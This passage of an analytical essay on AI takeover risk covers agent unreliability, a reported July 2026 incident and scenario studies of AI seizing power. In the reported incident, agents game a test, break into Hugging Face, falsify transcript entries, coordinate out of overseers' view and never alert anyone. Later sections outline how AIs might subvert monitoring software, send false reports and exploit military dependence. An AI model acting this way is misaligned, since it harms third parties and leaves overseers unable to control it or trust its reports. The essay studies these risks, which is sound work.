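Agents have also run real vending machines. Futurism describes one experiment in a newspaper's offices, in which one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. Later models have done much better in simulation, but simulated suppliers can use only the tricks their designers thought of. In a takeover, defenders would study the first attack and change their methods. They could also switch off the attacker's computers, which neither Diplomacy nor Vending-Bench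 allows an opponent to do.

### Could an unreliable agent keep a long plan secret?

High scores can hide erratic behaviour. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests, one of general assistance and one of customer service. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

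(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A success rate of 90% gives only 0.64. Consistency was low for all the models, including some from 2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose a lot. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely on average, but on the general-assistance test they had not become better at telling their successes from their failures.

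The paper's results fit the view of Kapoor and Narayanan, two of its authors, that capable AI may still be hard to use for important work. The results also suggest an objection to the claim that AI could take over. A secret plan that lasts for years has many steps, and a mistake at any of them might expose it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

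Copies can check one another before anyone acts, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same mistakes. If three copies review each step and each misses one mistake in five, all three will miss one in five if they miss the same ones, but only one in 125 if their misses are independent.

| Check on each step | Mistakes that get through | Chance of 500 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
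| None | 1% | 0.7% |
| Three copies with identical blind spots | 0.2% | 37% |
| Three copies with independent blind spots | 0.008% | 96% |

Low consistency strengthens this reply. If an agent fails at a task in one run and succeeds in the next, the failure isn't built into the weights, so another copy has a fair chance of noticing it. Mistakes that every copy makes every time are much harder to catch. Current models make both kinds, so their copies would probably fall between the last two rows.

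Checking makes a plot easier to detect, however, because every reviewer needs to know part of the plan and the reviews create more messages for overseers to find. Copies of an AI can test code before they use it, but they can't test whether a bribed technician will keep quiet. The calculation also underestimates a plot's chance of success in one respect, since it treats every mistake as fatal and most conspiracies survive some blunders.

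Unreliability therefore seems to me a serious obstacle to a plan that needs years of concealment, but a much smaller one to a quick attack in which failed attempts do little to set the attacker back. The objection also applies more to today's models than to the AI Karnofsky imagines. An AI that really matched the best human experts would be as dependable as they are, and people with ordinary reliability have kept some large secrets for years.

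## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

In the tests of hacking, persuasion and strategy, researchers set the rules and decided when to stop. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents went outside a hacking test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until a week after the attack ended.

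Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It concentrates on how the agents worked together, so the incident is unusually good evidence about groups of copies outside a planned experiment.

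### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string of characters, which it submits as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

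Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no access to the string. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they all got software from the same internal service, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task used that service to leave a request for help. Other agents found the request and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents were at most about 6% of the total, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

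Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how the test generated its secret strings, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and wrote in their reasoning that they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the string. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected.

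The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs there, or other clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and early the next morning it found a way to read data from one of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI, in under 13 hours they went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's system to administering several clusters of computers. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

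The two accounts differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels closely, but their account is more convincing because the agents already had the answers. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test, not to gain power for its own sake.

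### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board began, its founder met a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators emerged. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

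The agents also developed rules for sharing things. They named an owner for each shared file, asked each other to hold off, and vetoed plans. Once, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to it. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

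The rules often worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite its request to hold, and suspected that someone reckless or malicious had done it. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and two agents separately invented the personal mailbox. Agents also confidently predicted when their machines would restart, but were wrong.

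The group could still do things that no single agent could. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it normally cannot learn anything about how that answer is scored. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped running, and one of these attempts revealed part of how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones. They add that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were or how much of the coordination was a distraction.

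The agents broke into Hugging Face to find a general way to fool the scorer, but by 13 July they had not found one. OpenAI's statement that they "successfully completed" their objectives is therefore true only of the break-in.

The group's central mistake is an example of a shared blind spot. Hundreds of agents assumed that a scorer would read their records, and no agent that submitted the string could come back to say whether it had passed. People might have assumed the same, since the instructions and the paper both suggested it, but they could have asked the organisers instead of only asking each other, as the agents did.

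At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. By early that morning, all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had gone, and activity fell sharply. This does not prove that the group depended on its coordinators, because it lost many other members at the same time and had found little of use at Hugging Face. The remaining agents found another coordinator and gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service on 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out of its systems the same day.

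### Sacrifice and silence

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing budget left and urged them to try experiments that might crash their runs. Several runs crashed. When one recruit tried to delay, another agent told it that its task was already lost, while the experiment's result could save hundreds of others. The recruit's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

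Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although Mancur Olson's theory of large groups would predict that each agent would leave such risks to the rest. But the volunteers often gave up little, because many thought they had already failed. In the sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, the AI classifier listed helping others among the motives of only 21. Most wanted something that would also help with their own task.

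Shared weights alone do not explain this willingness, and training probably matters more. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. Its review found that in rare cases models had also learned to use improvised channels, and that training had then reinforced the habit. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common over one training run. This fits Shulman's view that unity comes from selecting cooperative copies, except that here nobody intended to select for a secret network.

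The agents' failure to alert anyone matters at least as much as their sacrifices. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulating a real person. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off joined it. That is close to the all-or-nothing response expected from copies of a model that receive the same invitation.

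The agents also tampered with some records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, and all the ones investigators found were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Even if those logs are separate from the transcripts, an investigator who relied on the transcripts could have been misled.

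### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. The agreement also limited them to seven questions. They could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

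OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and allowed them to include only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit they kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents.

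The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra does not believe the copies deceived the investigators, but sees no way to confirm it.

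The basic numbers are probably about right. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their dataset, and OpenAI's account of the attack matches theirs on the main events. The claims about altruism and skilful coordination are less certain, because they depend on examples that an AI selected and may have exaggerated.

### The five premises

Karnofsky's first premise is that AIs have roughly human skills. The agents clearly had them in hacking, since they broke into a real company's systems by combining new flaws they had found with exposed credentials. Their judgement was much worse. They attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped it hosted parts of the test, and the investigators could not find out whether the agents had any good reason to think so. So the attack required only a few strong skills and hardly any of the strategic ability that a takeover would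 need.

About 700 agents were enough to break into one company, far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, which suggests that access can matter more than numbers. But the incident doesn't show what a population that rivals humanity's could do, and OpenAI started every one of these agents.

Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt by the agents to earn money or rent hardware to run more copies of themselves, though they do describe a little barter, in which one agent offered to help another in return for the same help. The agents did use other people's accounts and a hijacked outside machine for storage and internet access. The only research they did was into cheating and hacking.

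Coordination is the premise that the incident supports best. Karnofsky assumed it without giving a reason, but the agents here had fairly ordinary reasons to coordinate. Many of them had the same problem, a general solution would help them all, and training had inclined them to collaborate. Agents from two different models cooperated without a secret plan. Still, agents that all want to pass a test would not come to want to overthrow anyone just because there are many of them. An agent that joined a revolt would also have much more to lose than one with an impossible task.

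The group would also have been easy to infiltrate. Anyone with access could post under any name. Some agents started signing their messages only on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, 19 had posted the keys needed to check their signatures. If OpenAI had been watching, it could have read the plans and probably posted false orders.

The agents never had a safe base. Their runs ended on 12 July without anyone having decided to stop an attack, and OpenAI later shut down the whole family of research models. The off switch worked, but OpenAI was slow to see why it needed to use it:

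- In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes through the internal service, and one team noticed some of this activity.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but they advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline after agents had compromised it, and the replacement wiped the board. The leaders responsible for security incidents still did not grasp that agents were communicating.
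- On 8 July, agents started a new board.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 and 20 July, a new alert finally led OpenAI to its own agents.

The agents therefore needed no great skill to hide from their overseers, because for two months the overseers did not understand what they saw. Some of what the agents had learned also remained after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A network that people keep shutting down could still make progress if each new group inherits the files or the training of the last. That is less than the base Karnofsky describes, but it would make a later attempt easier.

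### Warning shot or ordinary security failure?

Rao describes a dispute over the incident, with interpretations ranging from an early outbreak of machine civilisation to a common kind of security failure involving badly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges.

Patel's view in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) is close to the first pole. He counts three successive "civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI, and compares the founder of the July board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

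Newport calls the explanation of the swarm "relatively mundane" in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at VUB in Brussels, says in a piece published by the university that the agents developed no malicious intentions and were simply operating within an inadequate system of scoring and detection. She thinks describing them in human terms shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says talk of "going rogue" is convenient for AI companies for the same reason.

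The critics are right about the blunders. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But a company can be at fault and its agents can still be dangerous. Goedecke points out that if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns were human. OpenAI first treated the incident as mainly a security problem and now describes it as one of misalignment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

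Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism but takes the danger seriously. It describes a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. So no one can rely on a restraint like the July veto on emailing a stranger.

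Boudry argues that the agents' goals were short-sighted and, unlike those of evolved animals, gave them no stake in their own survival, which he finds somewhat comforting. The experiments in which agents risked their own runs fit this description. But indifference to their own survival is only partly reassuring, since it also makes Shulman's superorganisms effective.

Cotra gave the most alarming assessment, calling the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (quoted in Defense One, 2026). She wrote that, compared with the publicly known cases of six months before, it felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She based this on the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not on how many steps remained. She thinks another jump of this size might lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and that they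 will probably be capable of this by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could recruit newer and more capable models, disable monitoring and gradually gain control of the company.

AI no smarter than the best human experts could carry out the first stage of this route, and the events of July make that stage fairly credible. The later stages rely on more capable successors, so AI that stays at the human level may not be able to reach them. In the last stage, governments and armies depend on the AI so heavily that it can seize hard power, meaning weapons, soldiers and territory. Others, including Jake Steckler in his military argument, stress that controlling computer networks is far from having physical force. The July agents never came near the last stage, because they had no way to stop anyone from turning off the machines they ran on.

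## Scenario studies of how AI could gain physical and political power

To keep its machines running against people's wishes, an AI would need some control over things outside the data centre, such as soldiers, weapons, officials or power stations. No AI has ever had such control, so writers use scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI might gain it. The main scenarios describe four routes: armies could come to depend on AI, a human leader could use AI to seize power, an AI could kill people on an enormous scale, or cheaper machines could gradually replace people.

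### Armies that depend on AI

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares AI to cars, which police need once criminals have them. Developers need AI to fix software flaws if AI finds them faster than people can fix them, and auditors need AI to spot fraud if it becomes faster and subtler. She argues that every army would eventually depend wholly on AI to defend its country against other countries' AI-run armies. Because AI would then already be doing the army's work, it would not have to outwit the army.

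In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview from June 2023, Carl Shulman told Patel how this might end. A government gives its largely automated military an order, and the military does not obey. In Shulman's account, people have lost control much earlier, through the software that trains AIs, checks them for deception and limits their actions. That software runs on servers that AIs help to design and maintain. If the AIs subverted it, they could send their overseers reassuring reports and wait while people built more chips, robots and weapons. They would have good reason to stay where they were, since giant data centres are few and easy to find and people would keep supplying them, so the safe base in Karnofsky's argument would be the developer's data centre.

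This route requires AI that works well enough for armies to rely on it, hacks about as well as a top human expert, and can behave well for years. None of this requires more than human-level ability. Patel recalled that Ken Thompson, co-creator of the operating system UNIX, had hidden a login for himself in it, so a single human programmer has managed something similar. The long wait is harder, because the AI could be discovered or replaced during it.

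Cotra also makes a second argument, which does assume superhuman AI. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. The army and police would have to rely on that company. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use "superintelligent labor" to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Under the cap, the leading company could have more or faster copies than its rivals, but not smarter ones, and rivals could catch up by buying chips. One of her examples of dependence, propaganda that can persuade people of virtually anything, also goes beyond the cap. The argument about dependence doesn't need that example, because armies would want AI that was only faster and cheaper than people.

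One country's dependence on AI would not be enough to disempower humanity. Cotra suggests that the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments even if they wanted different things, as happens in *AI 2027*. This would be hard for AIs no smarter than the best humans, because they would have as much difficulty plotting with strangers as people do, and would then have to trust each other to share power.

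### Rulers who no longer need followers

In every coup and conquest so far, the leaders needed followers who could have refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could change that:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Strikes would then achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work.
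- The head of an AI company could have its AI workforce make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them. Those models might pass every security test, go into government and military use, and take part in a coup later.
- A few people could keep superhuman skills in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development to themselves.

Forethought says it focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power. The third danger depends on such AI, but the first does not. Few soldiers and clerks are top experts, and an AI that replaces them only has to do their jobs. The human leader provides the rank, the political judgement and the legal right to give orders. At minimum, this route requires obedient AI with the ability of an ordinary soldier or official, and robots for physical jobs.

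A coup of this kind leaves a person in charge, so it is not yet an AI takeover, though it is terrible for everyone else. It could become one if the AI had only seemed loyal. A ruler who had dismissed all the human soldiers would have nobody to call on if the machines stopped obeying. The ruler would have removed the human checks for their own reasons, so the AI would not have needed a plan for seizing power.

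An AI might also look for human partners itself. Shulman imagined AIs offering advanced technology to a country that has fallen behind, in return for servers and robots that people elsewhere can't switch off. Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish, but Shulman answered that each government would worry about another one accepting the deal. Shulman said we should expect such an AI to be at least as skilled as effective human politicians. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing southern conservatives that he was their ally and then turned against them as president.

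But Johnson could offer his allies influence in the Senate, and the AIs in Shulman's example offer technology far ahead of anything their partners have. An AI no smarter than the best humans would have much less to offer. A country that had fallen behind could download a model only months older and ask it for the same advice. Shulman also gives his AIs superhuman skill at arguing and making deals, which an AI limited to human ability would lack.

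Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which should stop one chief executive from controlling all those systems. This would help less if every provider's training methods produced the same flaw, which is the case Cotra worries about. A commenter on her essay thinks governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, at least in part. A company could then hardly overpower the state, but the head of government could more easily decide whom the AI obeys.

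### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set out to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.

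The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and spread out. It could not rule out extinction by pandemic, though Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that some communities would isolate themselves.

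Climate manipulation came closest to refuting the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls it "a true extinction threat" but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if any was missing:

1. The aim of causing extinction, since none of the scenarios could happen by accident.
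2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Nothing on this list obviously requires better thinking than a human expert's. The first item depends on aims, and the second depends largely on access. The third would require a very skilled conspirator, but some humans have been skilled enough.

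The fourth is the furthest from anything that exists, because the AI would have to run without human workers. If it still depended on them, it would stop running before it could reach the last survivors. Shulman discusses a possible solution, a "seed" of automated industry that could rebuild everything else, but calls it a very extreme technological demand. With present technology the seed would have to be enormous, partly because so many suppliers contribute to making a chip. Copies of a human-level AI might be able to design such an industry, but somebody would still have to build it, and people would see the construction.

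An AI that wanted to kill many people, but not everyone, would need only one expert-level skill, some concealment, and people or robots for the physical work, not the fourth item. Shulman adds that the threat alone could be useful, because governments might hesitate to destroy the data centres of an AI that could kill most of their citizens, much as they hesitate to attack a nuclear power. However, his AI makes this threat after a huge increase in its abilities. A capped AI that still needed human electricians would be threatening the people who kept it running, so governments might attack anyway, doubting that it would carry out the threat.

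The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone because people surrender long before that. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. On this view, an AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction.

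The point about time is good, and it makes extinction a possible later stage of the other routes. The Dutch example is weaker, because the German army had already invaded when the bombs fell. The Dutch surrendered to soldiers who could occupy their cities, and an AI would need something that could do the same. Another question in the reply is why an AI would limit itself to three methods. One commenter answered that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow scope, and that the obvious way to refute its study would be to name a fourth method.

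### Losing influence without a fight

The three routes so far all involve somebody who wants power or wants to do harm, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one that doesn't. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because neither can run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay workers because they need their labor, and make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, the wages would stop, and companies would have less reason to make things for people.

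Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its people badly risks a coup or a revolt, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, with automated police, might also become less responsive to its citizens.

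Taxing the companies to pay everyone an income would make citizens depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. The paper calls this remedy "shifting the burden" because it would protect people's economic position only for as long as the government chose to continue it.

For all this to happen, AI has to do most jobs about as well as an ordinary worker and cost less, with robots for the physical ones. That is well below the level of the best humans and requires no strategic ability. It could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Competition would push companies and countries to hand decisions to AI, because a company that had people check each decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept humans in charge of its economy and defence might fall behind its rivals.

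*Gradual Disempowerment* explains the loss of influence better than it explains why people could never reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over work is not permanent disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, the means to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. If the AIs were obedient, a government could order them to give the jobs back. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that anyone who resisted the pressure to hand over work would lose out to those who did not. That is plausible for a single company, but less so for a large country or a group of countries with a treaty.

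*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt this improvement, because people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for a while and might use them to restrict AI.

The outcome could also be milder than the word "disempowerment" suggests. In one version, people live comfortably on capital income or state payments but no longer decide much. In another, companies run by AIs outbid people for land and energy until many people struggle to meet basic needs. Both would count as disempowerment here if they were permanent, but only the second comes close to threatening survival.

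### The military objection

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, responds to Cotra's idea that an AI could seize hard power once armies depend on it. Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US military, thinks people who write such scenarios underestimate armed forces. In his view, an AI would need some combination of taking over existing weapons, building its own, and getting armed forces to stand down through threats or persuasion.

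His first point is that people operate and guard nearly all US military equipment and keep it off the internet. The United States has over 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, and hundreds of warships. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and run narrow software, not general-purpose models, and somebody has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

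An AI could therefore take over the arsenal only after the armed forces had replaced much of it with technology that does not exist yet. Steckler also argues that armed forces change very slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. While the armed forces were replacing their weapons, the world would become more alert to the risks of AI.

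Finally, Steckler argues that the obstacles compound. He accepts that none is insurmountable alone, but thinks this misleads people into dismissing them one at a time. The AI would have to want control, people would have to be careless enough to give it the means, and it would have to be able to defeat or deter armies. He would rather AI safety advocates concentrate on the nearer danger of poorly controlled military AI, which many of the same measures would reduce.

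The point about equipment is a convincing reason to doubt that an AI could win a war by hacking today, but it is less reassuring about the future. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that competition could push armies to take people out of decisions even if they would rather keep them involved. RAND also warns that millions of robots outside the armed forces might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

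AI can also influence an army without controlling its weapons, by helping to plan its operations. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a system at Nellis Air Force Base that drew up courses of action, which is normally work for military planners. Human pilots fly where their orders send them, so a system that drafts the plans can affect what they do. But a commander can reject a bad plan, and a plan to overthrow the government would be hard to disguise as a routine exercise. This kind of influence seems more useful for starting a war or weakening a defence than for taking power.

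If armies take 20 or 30 years to become dependent on AI, AI no smarter than the best humans could not exploit that dependence until then. It is hard to believe that AI would stay at that level for that long. Human-level AI could in principle gain power through military dependence, but a smarter successor would probably be the one to do so. Mass killing and AI-enabled coups in countries with small armies might not take as long.

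### How much do the obstacles compound?

Suppose a takeover has to get past ten obstacles, and it has a 90% chance of getting past each one if it has got past the others. The chance that it gets past all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

An attempt that requires ten steps will probably fail, even if each step looks very likely to succeed. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt has a chance of less than 3%.

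One reply is that the steps are not independent. A country careless enough to give AI control of its drones is probably also careless about testing the AI, and an AI that has taken control of the monitoring software can more easily hide what it does next. Another reply is that there are several routes to a takeover, so an obstacle that blocks one might not block the others. These routes overlap, however, because most of them require the AI to want power and to escape notice at first. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that both alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities matter for the total risk.

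The table uses only invented figures to show how these replies change the calculation. In its second row, half of all possible worlds are careless and half are careful, which moves the chance at every step 8 percentage points up or down from the average.

| Assumption | Steps average 90% | Steps average 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One route, ten independent steps | 35% | 3% |
| One route, in a careless or a careful world | 48% | 5% |
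| Three routes that share five of their ten steps | 55% | 7% |
| Three routes with no steps in common | 72% | 8% |

Both replies are right, and accounting for them can double the estimated risk or more. But the columns differ much more than most of the rows do, so whether a step has a 90% or a 70% chance matters more than how the steps fit together. Nobody knows how to measure that chance for a step like "the army hands over its drones".

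Dependence between steps can also lower the AI's chances, because success at an early step, such as an open attack on one country, could make later steps harder. The number of steps is somewhat arbitrary, since a sceptic can split one obstacle into three and a believer can merge three into one. The overall probability stays the same if they adjust the probability of each step to match, but people often give each new step the same 90%.

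### Coherent stories and likely ones

Shulman's reason for writing scenarios is that if something is quite likely to happen, it shouldn't be very hard to give a coherent rough outline of how. Patel objected that we can expect a stronger chess player to win without being able to predict the moves. Shulman answered that people can still describe the general method, such as building up a strong position and later converting it into captures. The chess objection is weak for AI no smarter than the best humans, because human experts should be able to think of most of the plans that such an AI could.

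In his test, failing to find a coherent outline for a disaster is stronger evidence than finding one. Suppose people could write a coherent outline for 95% of the disasters that will happen and 60% of those that won't. If a disaster started with a 5% chance, finding an outline would raise that to only about 8%, while failing to find one after a serious search would lower it to about 0.7%. These figures are invented too, but coherent stories about things that never happen are certainly common. Detail makes such stories more misleading, because each addition makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

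Scenarios involving reliance on AI, coups with AI workers and gradual displacement are all coherent in outline and, at least in part, don't require AI smarter than the best humans. The case for extinction is weaker. RAND's team searched for a conclusive extinction scenario and instead found one it could not rule out and another in which the role of AI was unclear. None of these studies establishes a probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that the figures insiders quote are best guesses. Insiders also use "doom" to mean different things, and some of them mean literal extinction.

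Scenarios are more useful for finding out what people would need in an emergency. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was a reliable way to tell who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. If two nuclear powers each blamed the other, an AI with only human-level skills could benefit a great deal from the confusion.
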